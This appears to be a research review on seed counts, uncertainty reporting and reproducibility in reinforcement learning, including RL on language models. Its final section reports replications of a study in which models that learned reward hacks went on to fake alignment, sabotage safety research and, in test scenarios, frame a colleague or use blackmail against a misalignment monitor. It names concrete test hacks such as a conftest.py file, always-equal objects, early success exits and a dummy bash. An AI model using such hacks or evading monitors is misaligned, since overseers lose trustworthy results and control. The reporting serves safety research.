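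Sticky actions test whether a policy is robust, not whether another team can get the same score. They also make old and new scores hard to compare, because they can lower scores sharply, as they did in Nagarajan and colleagues' experiment on Breakout. Version 5 of the Atari games uses sticky actions by default. Version 4 does not, but it remained available, and CleanRL's main Atari script continued to use it by default. Researchers could therefore follow common practice and still report scores on the deterministic games, so readers have to check the version number before comparing two papers.

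## Did researchers start to run more seeds and report uncertainty?

Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) showed how often five runs give misleading results. They advised researchers to estimate how many seeds a comparison needs and then run a statistical test on the difference. Few followed the advice. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) reported that 3 to 10 runs per task were still usual. Their plot of 19 well-known papers showed that five or fewer runs became common once the field moved from small tasks to Atari games.

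Agarwal and colleagues doubted that another call for more seeds would work. Five runs on each of about 50 Atari games can take more than 1,000 days of GPU time, so 50 runs per game would take more than 10,000. They proposed that researchers keep doing only a few runs but report how uncertain the results are. Their paper won an outstanding paper award at NeurIPS, and its methods have been adopted more widely than the 2018 advice.

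### A hundred runs on Atari 100k

Agarwal and colleagues used the Atari 100k benchmark to show what researchers miss when they use only a few runs. The benchmark gives an agent only 100,000 steps, or two to three hours of play, on each of 26 games. Most published results came from three or five runs. Agarwal and colleagues trained five leading algorithms 100 times each on every game, for a total of 13,000 agents. They then repeatedly drew small sets of runs from the 100, treating each set as if it were a separate paper.

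Papers on this benchmark usually rescaled each game's score so that 0 meant random play and 1 meant average human play. They then averaged the runs for each game and reported the median score across games. This median varied so much between small sets of runs that some published rankings were probably wrong. For example, the algorithm OTR had a higher published score than DER, but the 100-run data suggested that DER may be better.

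The team estimated that the median requires 50 to 100 runs, though many researchers believed that 20 or 30 would be plenty. They tested this by comparing an algorithm, SPR, with a copy whose scores they had raised artificially. It took about 25 runs to establish a 25 percent improvement and 100 runs to establish a 10 percent improvement. Even with 100 runs each, the medians of SPR and an unaltered copy could differ by 20 percent.

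The median also has a bias that depends on the number of runs. SPR's expected median was 0.03 higher with five runs than with 100, while its average lead over another algorithm, DrQ, was 0.08. Comparing a five-run median with a twenty-run median can therefore show a gap that comes partly from the run counts.

Running more seeds did not make every comparison reliable. The paper that introduced CURL, another of the five algorithms, used 20 runs, the most of any in the group. But it scored CURL by the maximum over several evaluations, while DER had been scored by its performance at the end of training. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER in the same way as CURL, DER scored far above CURL's published result, which showed that CURL had looked better because of the scoring rule.

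### Tools for a handful of runs

An invented example shows how the team's recommended tools work. Two algorithms, X and Y, each play four games, with two runs per game and scores on the human scale.

| Game | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1, 0.2 | 0.3, 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.5, 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.5, 0.9 | 0.6, 0.8 |
| 4 | 6.0, 10.0 | 1.0, 2.0 |

X has a mean of 2.34 and Y a mean of 0.79, but X's lead comes entirely from game 4. The interquartile mean (IQM) limits the effect of such outliers. It pools all the runs, drops the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. For X, that leaves 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, which average 0.60. Y's IQM is 0.65, so Y is slightly ahead by this measure.

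A stratified bootstrap interval shows how much that 0.60 might change with different runs. For each game, a program draws two of X's scores at random, with repeats allowed, so game 2 might contribute 0.4 twice. "Stratified" means that it draws separately within each game. The program calculates the IQM of the eight scores drawn, repeats the whole process thousands of times, and reports the range that contains the middle 95 percent of the IQMs. The interval is 0.45 to 0.75 for X and 0.55 to 0.75 for Y. When two intervals overlap, researchers should calculate one for the difference. Here the interval for X minus Y is −0.25 to 0.15, so these runs are not enough to tell which algorithm is better.

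The probability of improvement is the chance that a run of X beats a run of Y on a randomly chosen game. X wins none of the four possible pairings on game 1, one on game 2, two on game 3 and all four on game 4, which averages to 44 percent. This measure ignores the size of each win, so X's huge lead on game 4 counts no more than a narrow one would.

These methods gain precision by pooling runs across games, so ten runs on each of 26 games provide 260 scores. The IQM's intervals were much narrower than the median's. Using 200 runs of DER as a reference, Agarwal and colleagues found that intervals from ten runs per game contained the right answer about as often as they should, but intervals from three runs were too narrow. The method also treats the list of games as fixed, so the intervals leave out the uncertainty from the choice of games. Choosing different games can change which algorithm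 scores best.

A drawback of the IQM is that it drops X's failure on game 1 along with its success on game 4. Jordan and colleagues object that anyone who needs an algorithm to work reliably on every task should care about the low scores, so they use the mean. If one run in five stalls, most of the stalled runs will fall in the discarded bottom quarter, so the IQM hides much of the seed problem that researchers found in 2017. Agarwal and colleagues partly address this by also recommending a performance profile, a curve that shows the share of runs above each score. In the example, 75 percent of X's runs and 88 percent of Y's score above 0.3, while 25 percent of X's and none of Y's score above 3.

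### How doubtful were the published improvements?

Agarwal and colleagues applied these tools to results on three other benchmarks. They wrote that a number of published improvements on Procgen, a set of 16 games with computer-generated levels, were "only 50-70% likely". This figure is the probability of improvement, the chance that the new method beats the old one in a single run on a random game. It doesn't mean there is a 30 to 50 percent chance that the improvement isn't real.

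An improvement can be real even when the probability of improvement is low. If two algorithms have bell-shaped scores with equal spread, a 60 percent probability of improvement corresponds to a gap of about 0.36 standard deviations. Detecting that gap on one task would take about 120 runs of each algorithm. The Procgen comparison had 160 runs per algorithm, ten on each of 16 games, which is enough to detect a gap of this size if it is similar across games. Most of the 50 to 70 percent figures therefore suggest small gains, some of which may well be real. The result for UCB-DrAC is more damaging, because its inventors had claimed an improvement over a method called PLR, but its probability of beating PLR was only 40 to 50 percent.

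Results were worse on the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated robot tasks. Papers typically compared average scores on six tasks, and once Agarwal and colleagues accounted for uncertainty, most algorithms did not consistently rank above the ones they were supposed to have beaten. The team concluded that "a lot of the reported improvements are spurious", which goes too far. Overlapping intervals mean that a paper didn't have enough evidence for its claim, but the claim could still be true. The team makes the same point when it warns against significance tests and recommends intervals and effect sizes instead.

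On the full Atari benchmark, the algorithm M-IQN had a higher reported median score than a version of Rainbow, an older algorithm. But the confidence intervals for the two medians overlapped heavily, and M-IQN's results came from only three runs per game.

### Error bars in multi-agent papers

Those re-analyses covered selected papers. The best counts of what ordinary papers report come from cooperative multi-agent RL, in which several agents learn to work as a team. In *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL*, Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues (2022) reviewed 75 conference papers from 2016 to 2022 by hand. One-third gave no measure of uncertainty. The number of training runs followed no clear standard and was usually low. Standard deviations became more common towards the end of the period, especially in 2021. Experiments that removed one component of a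 method at a time also became more common, although about 40 percent of the 2021 papers still had no such experiments.

Published scores for QMIX, the field's most popular algorithm, differed widely on the same battle scenarios from the video game StarCraft. Differences in game version and training time explained part of this, but scores still varied among papers that used the same version and training time. Gorsane and colleagues recommended ten training runs and, for results across tasks, reporting the interquartile mean (IQM) with stratified bootstrap confidence intervals.

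A follow-up, *How much can change in a year?* (Singh, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2023), added 29 papers from April to December 2022 and found little change. The share of papers that reported no measure of spread was probably 33.8 percent among the older papers and 31 percent among the new ones. The wording is ambiguous, but the first figure matches the earlier one-third. The difference of 2.8 points amounts to less than one of the 29 new papers. The share of papers that reported their number of evaluation runs fell from 75 percent in 2021 to 63 percent in 2022. Nine months was also a short time for new advice to reach published papers, so these results are weak evidence that the reform had failed.

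Even when a paper has error bars, readers may not know what they mean. *Open RL Benchmark* (Huang, Gallouédec and colleagues, 2024) examined the shaded bands around learning curves in a selection of influential papers. Some bands showed one standard deviation, others showed half of one, one showed the full range from the worst run to the best, and one showed a 95 percent bootstrap interval for the mean. Several papers gave no definition. With five runs and a standard deviation of 100 points, a band of half a standard deviation extends 50 points either side of the average, while the usual 95 percent confidence interval for the mean extends about 124. The same two curves could therefore look separate in one paper and overlap in another.

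### Examples from 2026

There seems to be no comparable count for 2025 or 2026, in multi-agent RL or in the field as a whole. Recent papers can only illustrate the range of current practice:

- *GzDRL* (2026), which introduces a robot simulator, uses five seeds and a band of one standard deviation.
- *CIG* (2026), on exploration, also uses five seeds but reports the IQM with stratified bootstrap intervals. Its answer to a conference checklist calls this "the community accepted way" to get statistically significant results.
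- Liu (2026), in *Auditability Is Not One Property*, uses eight seeds on each of two small control tasks.
- *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) uses 50 seeds for each version of its method, with bootstrap intervals. Even when all 50 runs succeed at a task, it reports an interval of 92.9 to 100 percent for the chance that a new run would succeed.

The *CIG* answer suggests that Agarwal and colleagues changed what counts as good reporting. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a teaching text, cites them when it recommends bootstrap intervals. It also calls a result from one seed "an anecdote". But reporting an accepted kind of interval doesn't make five runs more informative, and the low end of the range of seeds has hardly changed since 2017.

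*Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) is an example of careful reporting. Tetteh and Fleming tested whether feedback from an image-recognition model makes a simulated car drive more safely. On the hardest of three settings, with ten seeds per method, the feedback was associated with a drop in the share of episodes with very high collision costs from 31.6 to 19.4 percent. The 95 percent interval for the reduction, based on resampling seeds, was 3.2 to 21.8 percentage points. When they trained the new method again with the same configuration, the rates differed from those in the first set of runs by 7 to 8 points on all three settings. They concluded that they could detect an improvement but could not estimate its size precisely.

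On the easiest setting, the same method appeared to make driving more dangerous, with a bootstrap interval of 5.3 to 35.3 points. That result comes from only three seeds per method, and bootstrap intervals from so few runs tend to be too narrow, so the evidence of harm is weaker than the interval makes it look.

### Why seed counts stayed low

Faster computers could have let researchers run more seeds, but researchers mostly used them to run larger experiments. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* notes that it is now common to test agents with millions of weights on dozens of tasks, each with the equivalent of 30 days of experience. It warns that five runs are almost never enough and that even 30 can be too few. With the same compute, a team can train 50 agents on one task or five agents on each of ten tasks. The second option covers more tasks, and intervals pooled across them make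 the paper statistically respectable, but the result on each task remains uncertain.

Researchers also had little reason to run more seeds. Jordan and colleagues list highly cited papers that used one, three or five, so a new paper with five looks normal. Extra runs cost money and may shrink a promising result. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledged that more rigorous evaluation usually leads to more modest claims, and they hoped that conferences and reviewers would demand that rigour. The NeurIPS checklist sets no minimum number of runs, so *CIG* could answer "yes" with five.

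Computing time is a weaker excuse for running few seeds where simulation has become fast. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) moved a set of safety tasks for simulated robots onto graphics processors, which made training up to 200 times faster than on comparable older benchmarks. They chose ten seeds after finding that their uncertainty intervals narrowed quickly up to five seeds and slowly after that. This is a better way to choose the number of seeds than following habit, but it doesn't show that ten runs are enough to distinguish two algorithms that perform similarly.

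### Can researchers afford a sound benchmark?

Jordan and colleagues argued in 2024 that habit is only part of the problem, because reliable rankings often take more computation than researchers have available. They ran each of eight standard algorithms about 334,000 times on each of 14 small classic tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart. These roughly 37 million runs let them measure each algorithm's performance almost exactly. They then simulated 1,000 benchmark studies at each of several sample sizes, from 10 to 1,000 seeds.

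With 100 seeds per algorithm and task, the average confidence interval was still 0.15 wide, or 0.18 with task weights that guard against a lucky win, on a scale where scores mostly lie between 0 and 1. Identifying the best algorithm could take hundreds or thousands of seeds, unless one was clearly better on every task. Jordan and colleagues also found that bootstrap intervals failed too often in small samples and advised against relying on them in general benchmarks with fewer than 100 seeds.

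This seems to contradict Agarwal and colleagues, who found ten runs adequate for the same kind of interval. Much of the discrepancy comes from their different standards. Agarwal and colleagues checked the intervals for one algorithm at a time, whereas Jordan and colleagues required the intervals for all eight algorithms to be right at once and used the mean, which is more sensitive to extreme scores. Jordan and colleagues also treated two algorithms as tied whenever their intervals overlapped. In a simple two-way comparison, a direct test of the difference needs only about half as many seeds. Their seed counts are therefore too high for a researcher comparing one new method with one rival, but half of several hundred seeds is still far more than five.

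Jordan and colleagues proposed that researchers rely less on rankings and do more experiments on how algorithms work. Of 144 non-theoretical RL papers at NeurIPS 2022, 91 percent compared performance, but only 35 percent included an experiment on how an algorithm works. As an example, Jordan and colleagues tested whether restarting an agent in rarely visited parts of a small four-room world would improve its decisions everywhere or only along its usual route. The restarts improved decisions over a larger area, which a comparison of final scores could not have shown.

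That experiment used 100 runs per condition, so researchers still need multiple seeds when they ask questions about how an algorithm works. Such questions help because researchers can choose ones that a tiny task can answer with little compute. Jordan and colleagues concede that these experiments are not always easier to analyse. They would keep benchmarks to check that an idea also works outside the controlled setting, but would make weaker claims based on those results.

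The paper seems to have drawn no direct published reply. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, makes a similar case, urging researchers to focus less on showing off what agents can do and more on understanding how they learn. Simulators that need little compute, like *CRAX*, partly address the problem by making 100 seeds practical on some tasks. Agarwal and colleagues had already doubted that more computing power would solve it, because researchers were still struggling with the statistics of 40-year-old video games. More computing power hasn't solved it for the most compute-intensive experiments. In RL on language models, *What Broke & Why* (2026) estimates that confirming a two-point gain takes about 99 seeds per method.

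Sharing runs can also reduce the amount of training needed. *Open RL Benchmark* collects nearly 25,000 training runs, with the settings, software versions and commands needed to repeat them, so that researchers don't have to train every baseline again. If a baseline's average is already known almost exactly, five runs of a new method give as precise a comparison as ten runs of each would. This requires the new runs to use the same version of the task and the same scoring rule as the old ones. Shared baselines can at most halve the number of runs needed for the new method, because researchers still have to run it themselves.

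## Does RL on language models show the same sensitivity?

Researchers build many model organisms with methods, such as GRPO, that they also use to teach language models to solve mathematics problems. If two runs of such a method can produce very different models, two copies of a model organism can also differ greatly. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) argues that the reproducibility crisis has returned, and that researchers who train language models on automatically checked answers are again presenting single-seed numbers as results.

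The word "seed" has two meanings in this literature. Changing the training seed produces a new training run, as it does in Hopper experiments. A language model also picks its words partly at random, so changing the evaluation seed gives the same trained model another attempt at the same test. Extra evaluation seeds, like extra test questions, cannot replace extra training runs.

### Gains that shrank in a standard test

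Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, tested more than 30 language models on the same mathematics problems, using the same software and type of rented machine. Several teams had used RL to improve a small model that DeepSeek trained on the output of its larger R1 model. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers over ten evaluations, plus or minus the standard deviation. AIME and AMC are American mathematics contests, and these tests have only 30 and 40 questions, respectively.

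| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 | 71.5 ± 3.9 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 ± 6.0 | 21.3 ± 4.2 | 75.0 ± 3.3 |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3 ± 7.7 | 22.7 ± 5.6 | 73.0 ± 5.7 |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7 ± 4.6 | 24.7 ± 6.5 | 69.2 ± 5.5 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 ± 5.5 | 24.0 ± 6.4 | 72.5 ± 5.4 |
| II-Thought | 32.0 ± 5.9 | 24.0 ± 4.1 | 79.5 ± 5.1 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 ± 4.3 | 27.0 ± 3.7 | 78.8 ± 4.1 |
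| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 | 76.2 ± 4.6 |

The Open-RS team reported gains of 10 to 15 percent on AIME, AMC and a third test, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no statistically significant improvement. They concluded that only DeepScaleR improved robustly on the starting model. That conclusion slightly understates FastCuRL's improvement. FastCuRL beat DeepScaleR on AMC and matched or slightly exceeded it on two others, and its gain of 4.7 points on AIME 2025 is about 2.3 standard errors.

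The paper goes too far in treating overlapping scores as a sign that the new models are not significantly better than the starting model. It plots the new models' average scores against the range of the starting model's individual evaluations, but an average of ten evaluations is much more precise than a single one. DeepScaleR's lead of 8.3 points on AIME 2024 is about 3.2 standard errors, even though the starting model might reach 37 percent in one lucky evaluation.

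The warning about single evaluations is sound, because with a standard deviation of 5 points, two evaluations of the same model differ by nearly 6 points on average. Hochlehnert and colleagues put the standard deviation at 5 to 15 points, but the 15 must be the range from worst to best score, because the standard deviation on 30 independent questions cannot exceed √(0.25/30), or 9.1 points.

Other choices in testing also moved the scores:

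- Changing the temperature (the randomness of word choices) moved scores by up to 15 points.
- Leaving out the chat template, the standard markers around a user's question, lowered the scores of models trained to follow instructions.
- Running one of the Open-RS models on five different computer clusters gave AIME 2024 scores up to 8 points apart.
- Switching between two testing programs moved one model from 22.2 to 17.7 percent. That is a difference of about four answers out of 90.

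Chance probably accounts for part of the hardware figure. If each cluster's score is an average of ten evaluations with a standard deviation of 5 points, the highest and lowest of five clusters would differ by nearly 4 points by chance alone.

Using more test questions doesn't correct for an inconsistent evaluation setup. Verma evaluated the same checkpoint of a search agent twice, each time on 500 questions per dataset. The agent averaged 30.8 percent in one evaluation and about 23.1 percent in the other, and the book leaves the discrepancy unresolved.

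All these figures describe finished models. The standard deviations in the table come from repeated tests of one published checkpoint per method. They support the claim that the DeepScaleR checkpoint is better than its starting model, but not that a second training run with the DeepScaleR recipe would do as well.

### Weak baselines and random rewards

Some of the reported progress depends on which model researchers compare theirs with. Several teams applied RL to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model, trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. On MATH500, a set of 500 math problems, the base model scored 64.3 percent and three RL-trained versions scored between 76.5 and 79.4. But the base model's developers had also released a version trained to follow instructions, which scored 82.9. A team that compared its model only with the base model would report a gain of 12 to 15 points, even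 though a higher-scoring model was already available.

Hochlehnert and colleagues concluded that instruction tuning remains superior to RL in this setting, with one exception, but their results are more mixed. All three RL-trained versions beat the instruction-tuned model on AIME 2024, scoring 22.7 to 30.7 percent against its 15.7, but none beat it on AIME 2025. The exception, Open Reasoner Zero, scored 31.6 on the Minerva test, below the instruction-tuned model's 34.9, although it supposedly won on every test by a large margin.

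The contrast between the two AIME years is more worrying than the ranking. An RL method called LIMR raised the base model's score from 20.7 to 30.7 on the 2024 questions, but the trained model scored 7.8 on the 2025 questions, slightly below the base model's 8.7. Hochlehnert and colleagues describe this as overfitting. The same pattern could also appear if researchers chose their settings or checkpoints by their scores on the 2024 questions.

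A baseline can also look weak because of how researchers test it. In one of Verma's evaluations, the trained model seemed broken because a limit of 512 tokens (pieces of words) cut it off before it reached an answer, and a program that extracted answers too loosely added to the confusion. With a higher limit and stricter extraction, the trained model scored 90.5 percent and its untrained counterpart 89.5 percent, a difference well within the noise.

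Even a real improvement over a fair baseline may not come from the information in the reward. Researchers can check this by training a copy of the starting model on a spurious reward, such as a random number assigned regardless of the answer's quality. If the copy improves just as much, the improvement did not come from the information in the original reward.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) included this control in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*. They made models reason in Greek through supervised finetuning, which trains a model to imitate examples, then used RL to remove bad habits the finetuning had left. The share of answers without the requested final line fell from 24 to 2.5 percent, and the share that leaked into the part of the output reserved for reasoning fell from 3.5 percent to zero. Neither habit changed under the random reward, so the real reward probably caused the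 improvement. They registered the tests before training. A third habit, ignoring requests to think in English, improved by 9.1 points but missed the target they had set in advance.

### How far apart do training runs end up?

Few studies repeat the RL training itself. Li Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did so in *WinDOM* for a model with about two billion parameters that learns to click on the right part of a screenshot. They ran GRPO three times from the same checkpoint, each time with a different seed for the optimizer, data order and sampled answers. They removed evaluation noise by always taking the model's most probable next token. One checkpoint got 278 of 510 questions right on each of three different GPUs.

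The three runs differed by at most 0.9 points on held-out examples from the training data, 0.6 on real professional software and 0.4 on a third test, where the gap was two questions out of 510. Three runs are too few to estimate a standard deviation well, and the true one could plausibly be as much as six times the estimate. Still, the runs agreed closely on all three tests, and none failed the way a Hopper run does when the simulated robot never learns to walk.

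The choice of starting checkpoint had a larger effect. Before RL, Li Chen and colleagues trained the model to imitate a larger model's correct clicks. GRPO from an early checkpoint of this stage averaged 66.3 percent on three outside tests, while the same recipe from a late checkpoint averaged 64.4. On one of the tests, the late-checkpoint model's score rose from 49.2 to 52.4 percent and then fell to 47.5, the level of the original model. All three seeds started from the early checkpoint, so their agreement doesn't account for variation from the imitation stage.

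Li Chen and colleagues say that the winning recipe beats every late-start or imitation-only model by more than the spread between seeds, on every test they report. This holds on the two outside tests where they measured the spread. On the held-out training examples, however, the winning recipe scored 76.5 percent, the same as the imitation stage alone. They also picked each recipe's best checkpoint by its average on the outside tests, which is a mild form of run selection.

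Other recent papers attribute differences to training noise without measuring it in their main comparison. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *QLPO*, modified GRPO to favour short correct answers and applied it to five models. On the three hardest tests, accuracy fell by at most 1.5 points compared with ordinary GRPO, a drop they call "well within the range of ordinary training stochasticity". That may be right, but noise could also explain gains of similar size, and the main results give a single accuracy for each model and method.

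The evidence for shorter answers is much better. Answers got shorter for all five models on all five tests, often by a third or more. Such consistent results across five separately trained pairs of models are hard to attribute to luck, even though the pairs are not five seeds of one recipe. But the size of the effect depends on the baseline. In the most dramatic case, answers averaged 17,138 tokens with GRPO and 6,621 with the new method. The starting model had averaged 9,265, so GRPO had nearly doubled the length.

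Cao, Wen and Chen (2026), in *When Correct Solutions Repeat*, trained with seed 42 unless they stated otherwise. On MATH500, their version of GRPO scored 77.09 and ordinary GRPO scored 76.57 on a summary of accuracy over repeated attempts. Even if their runs vary as little as those of Li Chen and colleagues, this half-point gap could easily be due to chance. Running more seeds would have been feasible. At 4.7 seconds a step, 8,000 steps of ordinary GRPO take about ten and a half hours on one graphics processor, so four more runs of each method would take less than 90 hours.

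In *MLToolBench*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested each model ten times on every task without retraining it between tests. Their full training raised one model's success rate from 35.6 to 69.2 percent, and a gain that large from one training run is good evidence that the training can work. Their comparison of reward schemes is less certain. On an outside set of 30 tasks, the checkpoint trained with their scheme scored 24.6, while one trained with an older scheme scored 19.2. Testing the same checkpoints more times can't show whether that gap would remain after retraining.

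These examples are too few to measure common practice, but they suggest that researchers have accepted the advice to repeat evaluations more readily than the advice to repeat training. Testing a finished model again usually takes much less compute than training another one.

### How many runs does a small gain need?

The answer follows from the standard error of a comparison, σ × √(2/n), where σ is the standard deviation between training runs. Researchers usually want an 80 percent chance of detecting a true gap Δ with a two-sided test at the 0.05 level. For that, the gap has to be 2.8 standard errors: 1.96 to reach the threshold and another 0.84 so that four experiments out of five clear it. Solving for n gives the number of runs per arm, meaning for each of the two recipes:

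n = 2 × (2.8 × σ / Δ)²

| Standard deviation between runs | 5-point gain | 3-point gain | 2-point gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 16 | 44 | 99 |
| 2.5 points | 4 | 11 | 25 |
| 1 point | 1 | 2 | 4 |

Verma gives the figures in the top row. The smallest entries in the table are too low because the formula assumes that researchers know σ. When they have to estimate σ from the same few runs, an entry of 4 becomes 5 or 6, and a single run per recipe is never enough.

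Halving the standard deviation cuts the number of runs needed to a quarter, so the accuracy of the 5-point figure matters a great deal. Verma, the book's only author, trained models on one to eight graphics processors and calls 5 points the measured standard deviation between seeds. In the chapter with the formula, Verma doesn't say which runs this figure comes from, but does warn that the formula should include only variation between independent training runs, not noise from a limited set of test questions.

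The book seems to break this rule itself. Its main table of results from several seeds gives standard deviations of 4.1 and 3.2 points for two models that had no RL training, so those seeds must be repeated evaluations on the 30 AIME questions. Verma also says that storing a model's weights in a compressed format cut the required number of runs from 56 to about 7. The formula gives those two numbers for a gain of 4.5 points and standard deviations of 8.5 and 2.9 points, which appear in the same table. But each of these standard deviations comes from only four evaluations, and a ratio that large between them would turn up about one time in nine even if the two formats were equally noisy.

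The formula is correct, but RL on language models has not been shown to need 99 runs. If a recipe's runs agree as closely as the three from Li Chen and colleagues, five runs per arm would be plenty to detect a 2-point gain.

Some recipes do vary as much as Verma assumes. Kirouane and Petrocheilos repeated one of their supervised finetuning runs with three seeds and got average scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 percent, a standard deviation of 4.4 points. This variation comes from training alone, because they always took the most probable next token in the tests. They calculated that they would need about 11 runs per arm for a 90 percent chance of detecting their largest difference, 6.3 points, and about 40 for a difference of 3.2 points, but they did not have the resources for either. They suggest that roughly one run in three comes out low, but they saw only one low run in three, which is compatible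 with almost any rate.

### Steady accuracy, unsteady behaviour

RL on a pretrained language model probably gives steadier results across runs than RL on a simulated robot that starts from random weights. The simulated robot Hopper has to discover how to move forward by luck, but a language model can usually solve some of the problems before RL begins. If it gets a question right 30 percent of the time, a group of eight answers contains at least one correct answer 94 percent of the time, so almost every run has correct answers to reinforce from the start. All the runs also begin with the same pretrained weights.

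RL may also teach models little that is new. In Verma's experiments, it raised accuracy on the first attempt by about two points, while the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts fell by about three. The models became more reliable at finding answers they could already find some of the time, and different runs are more likely to agree on those answers than on a newly learned skill. A KL penalty can also keep runs similar, but it can't explain the agreement between runs in *WinDOM*, because Li Chen and colleagues didn't use one.

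None of this stabilises behaviour that the reward doesn't measure. Suppose two of eight answers pass a test, and both happen to include a dismissive remark to the user. GRPO applies their positive advantage to every word, so the remark becomes more likely along with the solution. In another run, the passing answers might be polite. Most such accidents cancel out over thousands of groups, but the reward doesn't correct any drift that remains, as it would if the model got worse at solving problems.

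Kirouane and Petrocheilos's three finetuning runs show how differently two behaviours can vary:

| Seed | Average score | Reasoning in Greek | Requested answer line missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2% | 100% | 10% |
| 43 | 68.7% | 100% | 41% |
| 44 | 76.4% | 100% | 3% |

The language of the reasoning, which was the trait being trained, was identical in all three runs, but the rate of failure to follow a simple formatting request ranged from 3 to 41 percent. Someone who checked only the language would have thought the recipe reproducible. These runs used supervised finetuning, however, and GRPO might behave differently. When Kirouane and Petrocheilos later applied RL with a reward that ignored language, 98.2 percent of the reasoning stayed in the right language, so an unrewarded behaviour can also survive RL.

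Verma found that RL damaged a 14-billion-weight model's ability to reason at length. When the model answered without long reasoning, training raised its score from three to eight of the 30 AIME 2024 questions. When it reasoned at length first, training lowered its average from 45.8 percent to 22.2, a drop too large to attribute to evaluation noise. Verma concludes that updating all of a model's weights destroys this ability, while LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, preserves it. The evidence for this difference is weaker, because the LoRA model had 100 training steps and the damaged one 200, and the book's table lists only one or two models of each kind at this size.

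A direct test would repeat the same RL run several times and measure a behaviour that does not affect the reward. The closest experiments are the attempts to reproduce Anthropic's model organism. In their attempt, Golechha and colleagues did not consistently see high misalignment across runs.

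## What happened when other teams repeated an experiment linking reward hacking to broad misalignment?

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models which learned to cheat on coding tasks from the company's production training also began to misbehave in situations unrelated to code. As later teams describe the result, the models consistently pretended to be aligned, cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged safety research across tests. MacDiarmid and colleagues also found a simple remedy, inoculation prompting. When the training instructions described hacking as acceptable, the models still hacked, but the bad behaviour did not spread.

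Three teams had published rebuilds of this experiment by September 2026. Nobody outside Anthropic could do an exact repeat or a re-run, because the company has not released Claude's weights, its training tasks or the details of its training system. Each team had to substitute a different model, tasks and training system, so a result that differed from Anthropic's could come from chance or from any of these substitutions.

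### How the three rebuilds worked

In Anthropic's experiment, MacDiarmid and colleagues first made sure the model knew that the tests could be fooled. They either described the hacks in the prompt or used synthetic document finetuning (SDF), which trains a model on invented articles so that it learns the facts they state. They then trained the model with RL on coding tasks where the hacks work, and finally tested its behaviour outside coding.

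Golechha and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), followed this recipe most closely. They used the same three hacks: the conftest.py file, an object that counts as equal to everything, and a command that ends the program with a success code before any test runs. In the prompted version, they also used Anthropic's prompts, which describe the hacks and ask the model not to use them. They trained the 7 and 32 billion weight versions of Olmo 3, an open model, and the 20 and 120 billion weight versions of OpenAI's GPT-OSS. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only about 5 percent of the problems, so hacking was by far the easiest way to earn the reward.

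With the hacks described in the prompt, the team trained each model at three strengths of the KL penalty (β = 0, 0.005 and 0.02), for 12 combinations. With SDF, they set β to 0 and ran RL with two seeds on each model, for eight runs. A misconfiguration led to another eight runs in which the SDF models also had the hack descriptions in the prompt. For comparison, the team trained models in the same way with the hacks disabled. Anthropic's model Claude ran most of the experiments.

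In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, the second team, Yudelson and Ivanov, skipped the first step. They told their models nothing about hacks and let them discover their own. They used GPT-OSS-120B and Kimi K2.5, a much larger open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Their tasks called for a wider range of hacks, many of which depend on the details of the problem. GPT-OSS sometimes found a hack that didn't. On one set of tasks, it replaced bash, the program that runs commands, with a dummy that always reports success.

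Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained Meta's Llama-3.3-70B on 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, so that an honest solution fails. The prompt described two hacks, exiting early and hardcoding the expected answers. Each run took only 24 training steps, which made repeats practical, and they did five runs per condition with ordinary Llama and four with Llama trained on invented articles (SDF). These articles, which had a different purpose from Anthropic's, presented reward hacking as a helpful way to find flaws in training tasks. Jose and Stastny hoped that a model that believed this would not become misaligned when it later learned to hack.

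Two of the tests matter most in what follows. In Frame Colleague, the model works as a trading assistant and learns from emails that the firm will expand its AI trading programme if one more human manager is caught breaking the rules, and it can invent a violation. In Monitor Disruption, a company is about to switch on a system that can detect misaligned thinking, and the model has information it could use for blackmail to prevent the launch.

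### Hacking came back, and broad misalignment came back in places

| | Golechha and colleagues | Yudelson and Ivanov | Jose and Stastny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Olmo 3 (7B, 32B), GPT-OSS (20B, 120B) | Kimi K2.5, GPT-OSS-120B | Llama-3.3-70B |
| Source of the hacks | Prompt, SDF or both | The model's own exploration | Prompt, with or without SDF |
| KL penalty β | 0, 0.005 and 0.02 with the prompt; 0 with SDF | None | Not stated |
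| Runs | One per model and β with the prompt; two seeds per model with SDF | No count given | Five per condition; four with SDF |
| Reward hacking | Most prompted runs; only Olmo after SDF alone | Frequent | Nearly 100 percent in runs that learned to hack |
| Broad misalignment | Some, mostly on two tests | Almost none | Yes, and much more after SDF |
| Inoculation prompting | No clear benefit | Tested only in reverse | Prevented the effect |

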